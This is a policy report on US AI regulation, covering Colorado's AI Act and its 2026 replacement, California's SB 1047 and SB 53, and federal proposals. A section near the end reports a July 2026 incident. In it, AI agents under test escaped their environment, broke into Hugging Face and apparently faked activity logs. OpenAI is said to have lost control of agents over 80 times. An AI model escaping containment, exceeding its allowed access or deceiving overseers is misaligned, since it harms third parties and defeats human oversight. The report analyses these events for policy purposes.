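The bill passed the House 41–22 and the Senate 28–7, with half a dozen House Democrats joining most Republicans against it, according to The Sum & Substance's *“With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill*. Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, accepted the aim of preventing discrimination but worried that the rules could stifle a growing industry. He signed the bill on May 17, 2024, partly to start a national conversation about AI regulation. Forman, Glasser and Shah (2024), in *Colorado’s Historic SB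 24-205 Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with AI*, report that he also urged lawmakers in his letter to "significantly improve" the law before it took effect.

When Polis signed the bill, he endorsed the argument that it would hinder innovation, which gave opponents a reason to keep lobbying. In December 2024 the Business Software Alliance (BSA), which also commented in California, sent the legislature the software industry's proposed edits in a marked-up copy of the act, *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024). According to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* (2026), many people in the technology industry warned that companies would avoid doing business in Colorado.

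In a special session in August 2025, Colorado legislators considered several alternatives to the AI Act. One bill would have established that AI systems must comply with the state's existing consumer protection act and let the attorney general sue on that basis. This approach was close to the redundancy argument. Legislators could agree only to move the AI Act's start date from February 1 to June 30, 2026.

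A working group convened by Polis then negotiated a new text. Mondaq's *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated Framework* describes the group's proposal, which replaced references to "high-risk" AI with automated decision-making technology (ADMT), the term California uses. Polis signed the resulting law on May 14, 2026. Senator Rodriguez was the first named sponsor of both the 2024 act and its replacement.

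### xAI's lawsuit

While the legislature was still working on the replacement, Elon Musk's company xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok, sued to block the 2024 act. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026) lists four constitutional claims in the complaint of April 9, 2026:

- The act compelled speech and discriminated by viewpoint, in violation of the First Amendment.
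- It regulated businesses outside Colorado and burdened interstate commerce.
- Its key provisions were too vague.
- It violated the guarantee of equal protection.

xAI's commerce claim resembles the patchwork argument, and its vagueness claim restates a common comment-letter objection as a constitutional one. Its speech claim was newer. xAI wrote that the act would "force xAI to abandon its disinterested pursuit of truth", according to Mealey's *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State’s AI Act* (2026). That looks exaggerated for a chatbot discussing politics, since the act's duty of care applied only to systems involved in decisions such as hiring and lending. The claim is stronger if employers use Grok to screen applicants, because xAI would then have had to guard against discriminatory results.

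Two weeks later the Justice Department asked to join the case, and the court agreed. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* (2026) reports that the department relied on equal protection. The department was probably targeting an exception in the act under which using AI to widen an applicant pool for the sake of diversity did not count as discrimination.

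The law changed before any court ruled on these questions. xAI, the Justice Department and Attorney General Phil Weiser jointly asked the judge to suspend the case's deadlines. On April 27 a magistrate judge barred Colorado from investigating or penalising violations until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's planned request for an injunction, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). Weiser confirmed that the state would not enforce the 2024 act over the summer, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* (2026).

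The replacement does not take effect until January 1, 2027, so the 2024 act has nominally been in force since June 30, 2026. This has had little practical effect, because only the attorney general can enforce it. Forecasts that companies would leave Colorado and hopes that the act would reduce discrimination were never tested.

### The two laws compared

The table compares the 2024 act with the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026).

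| Subject | 2024 act | 2026 act | Objection answered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | AI systems that infer how to produce an output | Any technology that computes an output from personal data to help decide about someone | Overbreadth: no, the wording is wider |
| Link to the decision | Output assists the decision and could alter the outcome | Output is more than a minimal factor and affects the outcome | Overbreadth: slightly |
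| Excluded tools | Listed tools, unless a substantial factor | Listed tools outright; also advertising and fraud prevention | Overbreadth: yes, for these uses |
| Discrimination | Reasonable care against foreseeable risks | No new duty; existing discrimination law applies | Vagueness and cost: yes |
| Internal controls | Risk programme and yearly impact assessments | Records of compliance | Cost: mostly |
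| After a refusal | Principal reasons, correction, human appeal if technically feasible | Account of the software's role within 30 days, correction, human review if commercially reasonable | Cost: partly |
| Reports of discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days of discovery | None | Cost: yes |
| Differences from other states | Colorado's own tests | Colorado's own tests | Patchwork: no |

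The landlord in the earlier example would no longer have to assess the software for bias or run a risk programme. It would still have to post a notice, explain the score's role to rejected applicants and offer them a human review where commercially reasonable. If the software discriminated, the applicants would have to rely on Colorado's older anti-discrimination law. The 2026 act helps a little with those claims, because it allocates fault between developer and deployer and voids contracts that shift liability for a company's own discrimination to the other party.

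The 2026 act no longer requires anyone to check whether a business's software rejects one group more often than another, as the 2024 act required the business to do. This is a loss for the 2024 act's supporters, because a rejected applicant sees only one decision and cannot detect such a pattern.

Lawyers disagree about whether the law's reach shrank. An analysis by the law firm Mintz, summarised in PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026), concludes that both the definition of the technology and the new "materially influence" test are broader than before. Mintz is right about the technology, but its claim about the test is doubtful, because the 2024 wording covered outputs that could change a decision, while the 2026 wording covers only those that actually affect the outcome. The practical difference may be small, though, since legislators listed scoring,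 ranking and recommending as ways of affecting an outcome.

Some of the accommodations for regulated industries are also limited. Holland & Knight (2026) lists new provisions for creditors, insurers, schools and health care. A lender that sends the refusal notice federal law requires need not send a second one, but it must include everything Colorado requires in the federal notice. Health-care providers and insurers received more relief, since the act exempts most of their decisions about patients and policyholders or treats them as already compliant.

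### The same arguments return

The new law left important details to the attorney general, who must adopt rules on explanations, correction and human review by January 1, 2027. In June 2026 the Colorado Attorney General (2026) published questions for commenters and invited them to raise concerns about cost.

Industry groups repeated most of the old arguments in July. CCIA (2026), a trade association of internet and technology companies, wrote that ambiguities in the new law "could chill AI innovation in Colorado" and leave companies with different rules in different states. It pointed out that Colorado's threshold was much lower than that of California, whose rules cover only software that replaces or substantially replaces human judgment. AFSA (2026), which represents consumer lenders, called the law too broad and said it duplicated federal rules.

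The patchwork argument is accurate here. California's and Colorado's laws both take effect for businesses on January 1, 2027, and Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, calls their thresholds "vastly different". A landlord whose manager carefully weighs the score against references and payslips would probably owe nothing under California's rules but might have to send notices in Colorado. The landlord could follow Colorado's stricter definition in both states, but would then send Californians notices that California chose not to require.

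The Colorado Department of Law published a first draft on August 11 in *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), which also covers a new law on chatbots. The department offered two versions of "materially influence" and asked which to adopt. Standard 1 would count almost any effect that was more than "trifling", while Standard 2 would require the output to be a "substantial factor". The choice would decide whether some of the most common recruiting tools were covered, according to Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* (2026).

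The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which had also fought California's rules, replied in September. In its letter, *Comment on Colorado ADMT*, Crenshaw (2026) warned that the rules would deter businesses from using beneficial AI, might lead small firms to abandon it or "exit the Colorado market", and would duplicate federal law. Crenshaw gave no figures for these predictions, although the attorney general had asked for information about cost. Opponents had made nearly the same predictions about the 2024 act, even though the legislature had since removed the most expensive duties.

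The 2026 act already contained several of the exclusions the Chamber requested. Crenshaw asked the department to confirm that the law does not cover fraud detection or tools that summarise, translate or draft text for a human decision-maker. The act excludes fraud prevention and tools used solely for such tasks. It also excludes routine scheduling, another of the Chamber's examples, when it does not materially influence someone's pay or access to work. To that extent, the Chamber's complaint that the law was too broad overstated what it covers.

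The Chamber had a stronger case against the department's additions. The 2024 act required businesses to give the principal reasons for a refusal. The 2026 act dropped that wording and required only a description of the decision and the software's role. The department's August draft restored the "principal reasons", and Crenshaw objected that this went beyond the statute. The department can defend the change by citing its statutory authority to clarify the contents of these explanations, but restoring a requirement that legislators had just removed is hard to describe as clarification.

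Other objections were to practical requirements. The department wanted businesses to send most refusal notices through two channels, answer requests for more information within ten business days, and put some decisions on hold while a person reviewed them. California allows 45 days to answer similar requests. These complaints can be checked against the draft, unlike the forecast that firms would leave the state.

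### A second draft and the October hearing

The department circulated a revised draft on October 6 and held a hearing on October 26. Crenshaw (2026) acknowledged "a number of constructive revisions" in a letter for the hearing, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*. The department had chosen Standard 2, as the Chamber had asked, and confirmed that people could not demand "correction" of a score or prediction.

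The Chamber nonetheless incorporated its September objections into the new letter and added more specific ones. The most important was about the revised draft's presumption that software influenced a decision if its output was about the person, the decision-maker looked at the output, and the decision was consistent with it. Businesses can rebut the presumption by showing, for example, that the decision-maker independently reviewed substantial information.

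Crenshaw argued that this presumption confuses correlation with causation and "penalizes accuracy", because a manager who reaches the right answer alone will often agree with a good tool. The criticism fairly describes how the presumption starts but exaggerates its effect, because the business can rebut it. Only the business knows how its manager decided, so it makes sense to ask it for the evidence. New York City instead left that judgment to employers, and very few published audits.

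Crenshaw incorrectly wrote in both letters that the statute requires only a trained human reviewer with authority to override the decision. Under the 2026 act, the reviewer must also consider relevant primary evidence, must not default to the software's output, and must have enough information to understand how the software produced it. Some of the draft's additions do go further than the act, such as the August requirement that the reviewer not be a subordinate of the person who made the decision, which a small landlord might be unable to meet.

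The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, had the opposite complaint, though they called the draft on automated decisions a positive step. EPIC lawyer Kara Williams testified that "many of the draft rules will allow deployers to continue to avoid responsibility", the same loophole argument that advocates had made in New York and California.

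The revised draft gives the advocates some reason to worry. A landlord could ask its manager to record in every case that references were considered, then use those notes to rebut the presumption even if the manager relied only on the score. The attorney general would have to investigate to find out what the manager relied on. For 2026–27 the legislature gave the department $46,190 to implement the act, assuming it would need less than half of one additional employee. New York City's weak enforcement makes the advocates' prediction plausible, though nobody can test it until the law applies.

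Narrowing the law changed the objections but did not end them. The general warnings about innovation and departing firms continued almost unchanged, which suggests that they depend little on what a particular law requires. Objections to specific provisions changed with the text. The Chamber, for example, supported Standard 2 after the department adopted it and turned its objections to the presumption. The comparison is limited because commenters on a rule have a legal incentive to record every objection, and because the department had added duties that the legislature had not written. The title of Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) suggests that some federal officials were still dissatisfied, although their opposition is also part of a wider campaign for preemption.

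### Final rules and the January deadline

The department appears not to have issued final rules by early December 2026. The act does not make its January 1 start conditional on finishing the rules in time, although Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* (2026) describes it that way. Businesses could therefore owe explanations under the statute before they know what the rules require.

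For this reason, the Chamber's complaint about timing is its strongest. It asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties, or for staged deadlines. It also objected that the department had published no quantitative estimate of compliance costs. That criticism is fair, but the Chamber's September letter didn't include one either. Colorado lets anyone request a cost-benefit analysis of a proposed rule, but only within five days of its publication, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*.

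The department answered that the attorney general would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. Crenshaw noted that such a statement does not bind anyone later. The act itself gives firmer protection, because until 2030 the attorney general must generally give a business notice and 60 days to fix a correctable violation, unless it was knowing or repeated. This correction period does not replace a year of preparation, but it makes heavy penalties for honest mistakes in early 2027 unlikely.

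From January 2028, the attorney general must report each year how many enforcement actions the state has filed and how many businesses failed to correct violations in time. Nobody has to report how many applicants received an explanation, how often human reviewers overturned a decision, or whether the software treated groups differently.

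## California's frontier AI bills, SB 1047 and SB 53

The laws in New York City and Colorado deal with software that helps judge individual people. California has also tried to regulate frontier models because of the damage they might do to the public, for example by helping someone build a weapon. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced the first bill, SB 1047, in February 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September and signed SB 53, a lighter bill by Wiener, a year later.

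### What SB 1047 required

SB 1047 covered a model if training it cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. No model known in 2024 was that advanced, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. A modified version counted as a new model only if the modification took at least 3 × 10^25 operations, according to *Guide to SB 1047* by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. A start-up that spent $2 million adapting a covered model for hospitals would therefore have had no duties under the bill.

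SB 1047 targeted a few kinds of disaster. A California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis of an early version lists mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and $500 million of damage by a model that acts on its own in a way that would be criminal for a human.

Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft and misuse, write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down completely, according to Inside Global Tech, a law-firm blog on SB 1047. The California Legislature's late version of the bill would also have barred the developer from releasing the model, or using it for anything other than training or "reasonable evaluation", if there was an "unreasonable risk" of one of the listed disasters. From 2026 an outside auditor would have checked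 compliance every year. Developers would have had 72 hours to report safety incidents to the attorney general, who could have sought penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30% for a repeat violation.

Wiener weakened SB 1047 in August 2024. He replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty of "reasonable care", removed a planned regulator, the Frontier Model Division, but kept a board with fewer powers, and mostly limited penalties to cases where harm had happened or was imminent.

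### The case against the bill

OpenAI, Meta, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, several well-known academics and eight of California's members of Congress opposed SB 1047. Their letters contain nearly all the usual arguments against AI-specific rules.

The members of Congress made the prematurity argument when they told Newsom that the bill's concerns were "hypothetical", and some technology executives called them science fiction. Wiener told KQED, a public broadcaster, that people were already trying to cause these harms and the question was whether AI would make it easier to shut down an electric grid or build a chemical weapon. This was a good answer to the claim that the harms were imaginary, but it did not show that AI models were adding to them, which was the point in dispute.

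Opponents also called "reasonable care" too vague. The phrase comes from negligence law, where courts often compare a defendant with what careful people in the same trade do. In 2024, AI developers had few settled practices for testing frontier models. The bill required them to consider industry best practice and federal guidance, but little of either existed, so a developer might have learned only in court what counted as reasonable. The objection was accurate about the text, although any general duty of care would have had the same problem until the industry developed settled practices.

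Meta, and the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li in an article for Fortune, argued that the bill would harm open models. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot recall them or stop strangers from removing the safeguards. The amended bill partly addressed this. The shutdown duty covered only models that firms "directly control", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), and anyone who modified a model heavily enough became responsible for the new version. Supporters replied in *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* that a developer could still publish any model after testing it and reasonably judging it safe. But that judgment would have had to allow for people who strip out safeguards, so publishing weights would have been harder to justify than offering the same model through a website. The opponents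 were right that the bill would have discouraged open releases, though nobody can say how many it would have stopped.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, predicted that the bill would "lead California's world-class engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state" (quoted in Maginative's *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements*). Wiener pointed out that the bill applied to any developer doing business in California, wherever its offices were. A company that moved to Texas would still have been covered unless it gave up its Californian customers. Kwon's prediction might still have held for founders who disliked the state's politics, but it was a weak claim about compliance costs.

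OpenAI and the members of Congress also argued that frontier AI was a federal matter. Their argument depended on a federal rule being adopted, but in September 2026 Mission Local reported that the United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law.

### Supporters, and Anthropic's two letters

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared computing's Turing Award for their work on neural networks, signed a letter with two other professors calling the bill the minimum for effective regulation. Safety groups such as Encode and the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm sponsored the bill.

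Supporters argued that the cost would be small, because the bill covered very few developers and many of them already ran similar tests under voluntary commitments. But if the leading companies were already doing most of what the bill required, it would have changed little there. The supporters' better argument was that a company can abandon a voluntary commitment when a competitor gets ahead.

In July 2024 the AI developer Anthropic told Wiener it would support SB 1047 only if he amended it. Anthropic wanted him to remove the new regulator and most enforcement that could take place before any harm, and to rely on penalties afterwards. Wiener made some of these changes in August. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs, though he said he was uncertain.

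OpenAI sent its letter opposing the bill the same week, about the same amended text. The two companies were building similar models in the same city and would have had nearly the same duties, so compliance costs cannot explain much of their disagreement. Kwon's forecast of departures therefore looks more like one company's opinion than a finding about the industry.

### Newsom's reason for the veto

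Newsom objected in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) that the bill regulated models by their cost and computation instead of their actual risks. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove "equally or even more dangerous", so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model.

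Newsom partly sided with Wiener on whether to leave AI regulation to the federal government. According to Legal Dive, he wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", provided it rested on "empirical evidence and science". This condition is a mild form of the argument that regulation was premature. Wiener replied that the veto left companies with "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers".

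CCIA's *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025) attributes Newsom's veto of SB 1047 to concerns that the bill was too broad and not based on risk. Newsom also thought the bill was too narrow because it ignored small models. Yet SB 53, which he signed a year later, also applies only to developers of very large models.

### The expert report and SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked for advice from a group of experts led by Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank; and Li, who had opposed SB 1047. The group's report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (June 2025), endorsed no bill but recommended an approach called "trust but verify", in which companies design and publish their own safety practices and others check what they claim.

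Wiener rewrote SB 53 to follow the report. A California State Assembly committee analysis called it "narrower than its predecessor" and noted that the bill set no standards for the safety plans. Developers only had to explain whether and how they managed catastrophic risks. Newsom signed the bill on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026.

| Subject | SB 1047, as vetoed | SB 53, as enacted |
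|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Required before training, with reasonable care against the listed disasters | Large developers publish a framework of their own design and must follow it |
| Release | Barred if the risk is unreasonable | Allowed after publishing a transparency report |
| Internal use | Same bar, except for training and reasonable evaluation | Summary of catastrophic risks sent to the state, normally every three months |
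| Shutdown capability | Required for models the developer controls | Not required |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | Not required |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected |
| Largest penalty | 10% of training compute cost, 30% for repeats | $1 million per violation |

SB 53 kept SB 1047's disclosure duties and whistleblower protection but dropped the duties to take specific action on a dangerous model, except where a company writes them into its own framework. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to technology industry lobbying.

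Several opponents of SB 1047 were more receptive to SB 53. Anthropic endorsed the new bill, and Meta called it "a step in that direction", meaning toward rules that balance safety and innovation, according to TechCrunch's *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI’s dangers*. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had criticised SB 1047, called SB 53 a "victory for reasonable voices". OpenAI was less supportive and asked California to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed a parallel European code or a safety agreement with a federal agency.

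The opponents of SB 1047 who supported SB 53 did so mostly because it dropped what they had disliked, so their support does not show that they had changed their minds about the earlier bill. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, by contrast, kept up its general warnings after Colorado narrowed its law.

### New York and Illinois

New York followed the same course in less time. Its legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators amend it. The amendment became law in March 2026 and, according to the IAPP, brought the act "neatly into alignment with California". But New York requires incident reports within 72 hours and allows a penalty of $3 million for repeat violations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). It also lets regulators write detailed rules, which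 California's law does not.

Illinois then passed a similar law in mid-2026 that brings back one of SB 1047's central duties, a yearly independent audit (KPMG's summary of the three state laws). The patchwork argument is weaker here than for automated decisions, because a developer can meet the strictest versions of the reporting and audit duties by reporting incidents within 72 hours and paying for one audit a year. The companies concerned are also among the richest in the industry.

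### The forecasts after a year of SB 53

Anthropic published a framework for SB 53 in December 2025, before the law took effect. OpenAI also has a public framework, which it was rewriting by August 2026. It is harder to establish whether developers follow these frameworks. In February 2026 a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and OpenAI denied it (Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim* (2026)). At a hearing on August 10, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

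The state does not appear to have fined anyone under the law. There is no official count of incident reports yet, because the state's emergency services office does not have to start publishing yearly, anonymised figures until 2027. Bauer-Kahan also said that when the law passed, no company's models were dangerous enough to require a report. With almost no reports required at first, the law produces little evidence, though producing evidence was supposed to be its main purpose.

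Kwon's forecast that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave concerned SB 1047, so nobody ever tested it. SB 53 has not driven the main developers away. California's lawyers still described the state in November 2026 as home to many of the companies at the forefront of AI, and OpenAI itself was asking Sacramento for more regulation. Nor is there any sign of slower releases. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out the law, notes striking advances in mathematics and coding during the year after SB 53 passed. (Cuéllar, who co-led the expert group, is one of its writers.)

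This experience doesn't refute the warnings about SB 1047, because publishing a document costs a frontier developer very little, while an audit or a bar on release might have cost much more. It does count against any claim that all frontier-specific laws drive companies out.

### The July 2026 incident and the word "hypothetical"

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic and Meta soon disclosed similar escapes. A serious loss of control had therefore occurred less than two years after the members of Congress called the bill's concerns hypothetical.

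Wiener's claim to Mission Local that "It turns out we were right, and the critics were wrong" is too strong. SB 1047 was meant to prevent mass casualties and damage of $500 million or more, whereas Hugging Face reported that the intruders had accessed five customer datasets. The incident showed that some critics were wrong to say that no model would soon act this way. It did not show that disasters on the bill's scale were near, though it makes doubts about that harder to defend. Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, who had signed the letter, told Mission Local that they did not regret opposing the bill. Khanna still wants a federal regulator.

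The incident was a clearer failure for SB 53. Jonathan Snow of the state's emergency services office testified that it "did not meet the threshold" for a report, and the public learned of it from the companies. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, the law counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The law also covers models that dangerously deceive their developers outside an evaluation. That provision could arguably have applied to agents that faked their activity logs, but the office did not read it that way.

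Wiener had described the bill more broadly. A 2025 press release on the California State Senate website gave "major cyber-attacks, or loss of model control" as examples of what companies would have to report. Supporters who relied on that description were wrong about what the final law required.

Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the break-in, which is plausible for the bill's reporting requirement. Developers would have had to report incidents that demonstrably raised the risk of a listed disaster, including those in which a model acted on its own or the developer's controls failed. Lawyers could still have disputed whether the break-in "demonstrably" raised that risk.

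The claim that SB 1047 would have prevented the incident is doubtful. Its ban on unreasonable risk exempted "reasonable evaluation", and the agents were taking a cybersecurity test. Its yearly audits would not have begun until 2026, so the first one might not have been finished by July. Nathan Calvin of Encode argued more modestly that the state "could have started to work" on mandatory audits and measures against loss of control.

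The public would probably have learned more afterwards if the law had required an audit. The research groups METR and Redwood Research investigated with OpenAI's permission, and agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked or how it had handled the failure. An auditor working under a legal requirement would have had less reason to accept such terms, although OpenAI would still have chosen and paid the auditor.

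In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, with a duty to monitor them for serious incidents, and to require stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). But OpenAI would define a serious incident as conduct that could get past another company's security and compromise its confidential information. That definition would cover what happened at Hugging Face but apparently not agents that only took over a developer's own systems, which the state alleges also happened at OpenAI. In November, Ziosi and colleagues still listed fuller reporting of serious incidents among the things California needs to do.

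### California's suit and the claim that existing law is enough

On November 16, 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the Civil Code's provision on public nuisance, meaning interference with rights that a community shares. Neither statute is about AI, but the ban on "unlawful" practices lets the state rely on breaches of other statutes, so SB 53 could still enter the case indirectly.

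The suit gives the redundancy argument some support, because the state was able to bring a case about autonomous software within four months under old, general statutes. At the end of September, Bonta had also served an investigative subpoena for information that SB 53 had not required. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

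The suit also shows gaps in existing law. Bonta could act only after the break-in, and he complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with a "smattering" of public information and redacted messages. The state asks for $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the total would be $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. However, courts can count violations in other ways, and the state also seeks the profits from the alleged conduct.

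The unfair competition claim depends heavily on what OpenAI had promised. Bonta alleges that the company assured the public of strict controls and constant monitoring while ignoring signs that its agents had escaped. A developer that had promised nothing would be harder to accuse of deception. SB 53 may make such claims easier to bring under the older unfair competition law, because it requires large developers to publish the kind of promises that can support a deception claim.

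The nuisance claim could go further. If the state wins, a judge could order OpenAI to contain and monitor its models, which would bring back part of what SB 1047 would have required, but for one company and without an expert regulator. No court has ruled on any of this. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards, and that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified (Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). If Pusateri is right that the whole industry has this problem, that is a reason for a general rule, since a judgment against OpenAI would not bind its competitors.

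## Federal and EU proposals on frontier AI, 2024–2026

A federal or EU rule, unlike a judgment against OpenAI, could bind every frontier developer. US and EU officials have been collecting arguments about such rules since 2024.

### Models with downloadable weights

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI told the Commerce Department to consult the public about open models. NTIA, part of the department, did so in early 2024, and most commenters favoured openness. Supporters argued that researchers can inspect open models, that small firms can adapt them without depending on a large developer, and that a hospital can run one without sending patients' data elsewhere. They also warned that American limits would help China. Opponents mainly argued that nobody can undo a release.

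In its July 2024 report, NTIA advised the government to monitor open models but not restrict them for the time being. It considered how much danger open weights add to what people can already do with closed models and public information, and found too little evidence to justify limits. In effect, the agency accepted the argument that restrictions were premature. That argument is strongest when any harm done while officials wait can be reversed, but the other side disputed that it could be. NTIA's plan also relied on officials recognising a dangerous capability before anyone published a model that had it.

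The United States imposed no limits on open models, and Chinese developers took the lead in them anyway. On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that American companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, are adopting Chinese open models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). Supporters of openness were right that users would turn to Chinese models if American ones were unavailable, but regulation did not make the American ones unavailable. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their strongest models private, although no law requires it.

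These facts also pose a problem for people who wanted limits. An American restriction would not have kept capable weights out of circulation, since the best downloadable models now come from developers outside US control. The chairs warned that removing the Chinese models later would take years, which resembles the argument that releasing weights can't be reversed. But their warning was about companies' dependence on a product, and it doesn't answer NTIA's question about how much danger open weights add.

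The chairs want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Richards (2025), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, had already noted that such bans would be hard to apply because open models often have contributors in many countries and exist in many modified versions. If an American company retrains a Chinese model and publishes the result under its own name, a regulator would have to decide whether the new model is Chinese. This objection is reasonable, and the chairs' proposal will need to answer it.

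### Reports on large training runs

In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed requiring developers to report every three months on any training run that used more than 10^26 operations, including runs planned for the next six months. Owners of very large computing clusters would also have had to report. The Bureau could then have asked developers about their safety tests and how they protected their model weights. It expected the rule to cover no more than about 15 companies.

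Commenters objected to the proposed reporting frequency, and several preferred yearly reports. California has since set an interval similar to the proposed one for risk summaries under SB 53, with no sign that it has slowed developers down. But a summary takes less work than a government questionnaire, so the comparison weakens the objection without refuting it.

Confidentiality was a more serious concern, because one agency would have held every leading developer's training plans, test results and security arrangements, which foreign spies would want. Trading firms had raised a similar fear when the CFTC wanted access to their source code. The Bureau relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that restricts officials from disclosing information they collect under it, but that restriction wouldn't protect the information from hackers.

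Opponents also argued that the Act did not authorise a permanent reporting system for commercial products. The Act lets the government gather information about industries that matter to national defence, and the Bureau had mostly used it for one-off surveys. Under *Loper Bright*, a court would have had to decide the question without deferring to the Bureau.

No court reviewed the proposed rule, because President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, and the Bureau never issued a final version. The predictions about leaks and burden were therefore never tested. Had the rule been in force in 2026, the Bureau could have asked OpenAI how it contained its agents before they broke into Hugging Face in July. But the proposal covered only information and would not have obliged OpenAI to fix anything.

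### The 2025 request for rules that hinder AI

In September 2025, under the next administration, the White House science office instead asked which federal rules "unnecessarily hinder" AI. It suggested that many old rules suffer from a "regulatory mismatch" because they assume that a person does the work. Axios' *White House fields feedback on AI red tape* reports that the office received hundreds of comments, and that many industry groups asked the federal government to preempt state laws, speed up permits for data centers, and rely on existing rules instead of writing new ones.

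The Chamber's letter shows that whether the mismatch theory holds depends heavily on the rule. Richards asked regulators to drop the requirement for manual controls in self-driving cars and to let drug companies send prescribing information electronically instead of on paper. Both rules seem to have been written for older technology.

Richards then applied the same reasoning to the requirement that lenders tell applicants why they were refused credit, which makes it hard to use models that nobody can explain. The Chamber proposed an "explainability safe harbor" for lenders that govern such models internally. The mismatch theory fails here because the requirement exists so that applicants can learn the reasons, and an opaque model can't supply them.

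Two of the letter's requests are also hard to reconcile. Richards asked agencies to examine how current law already regulates AI so that they could remove duplicate rules, but also asked them to loosen several of the laws that already apply to AI. These included SR 11-7, the bank guidance that financial firms had relied on in 2021 to argue against AI-specific rules. The Chamber also wanted discrimination claims about AI to require proof of intent. Regulators moved toward the Chamber's position on both issues in 2026, but that doesn't show the letter influenced them, because Axios reported that the administration clearly favored deregulation before any comments arrived.

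*Comments from the Electronic Privacy Information Center* accepted that Congress and agencies wrote many existing rules without AI in mind, and called this "an argument for more fulsome protections, not less". EPIC asked the White House to withdraw the request because it invited complaints about existing rules but not suggestions for new ones. It also argued that repealing rules would punish companies that had already spent money to comply, an argument businesses usually make. The Center for Democracy and Technology, another advocacy group, worried that officials would treat civil rights laws as mismatched to AI, and asked for mandatory independent audits of AI used in areas such as housing and lending.

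EPIC's reversal is logical, but it requires showing, for each harm, that current law fails. The letter lists many harms, from deepfakes to biased sentencing, but seldom identifies the missing law. One example, companies sharing pricing data "in violation of antitrust laws", is a complaint about enforcement and suggests that existing law already covers the conduct.

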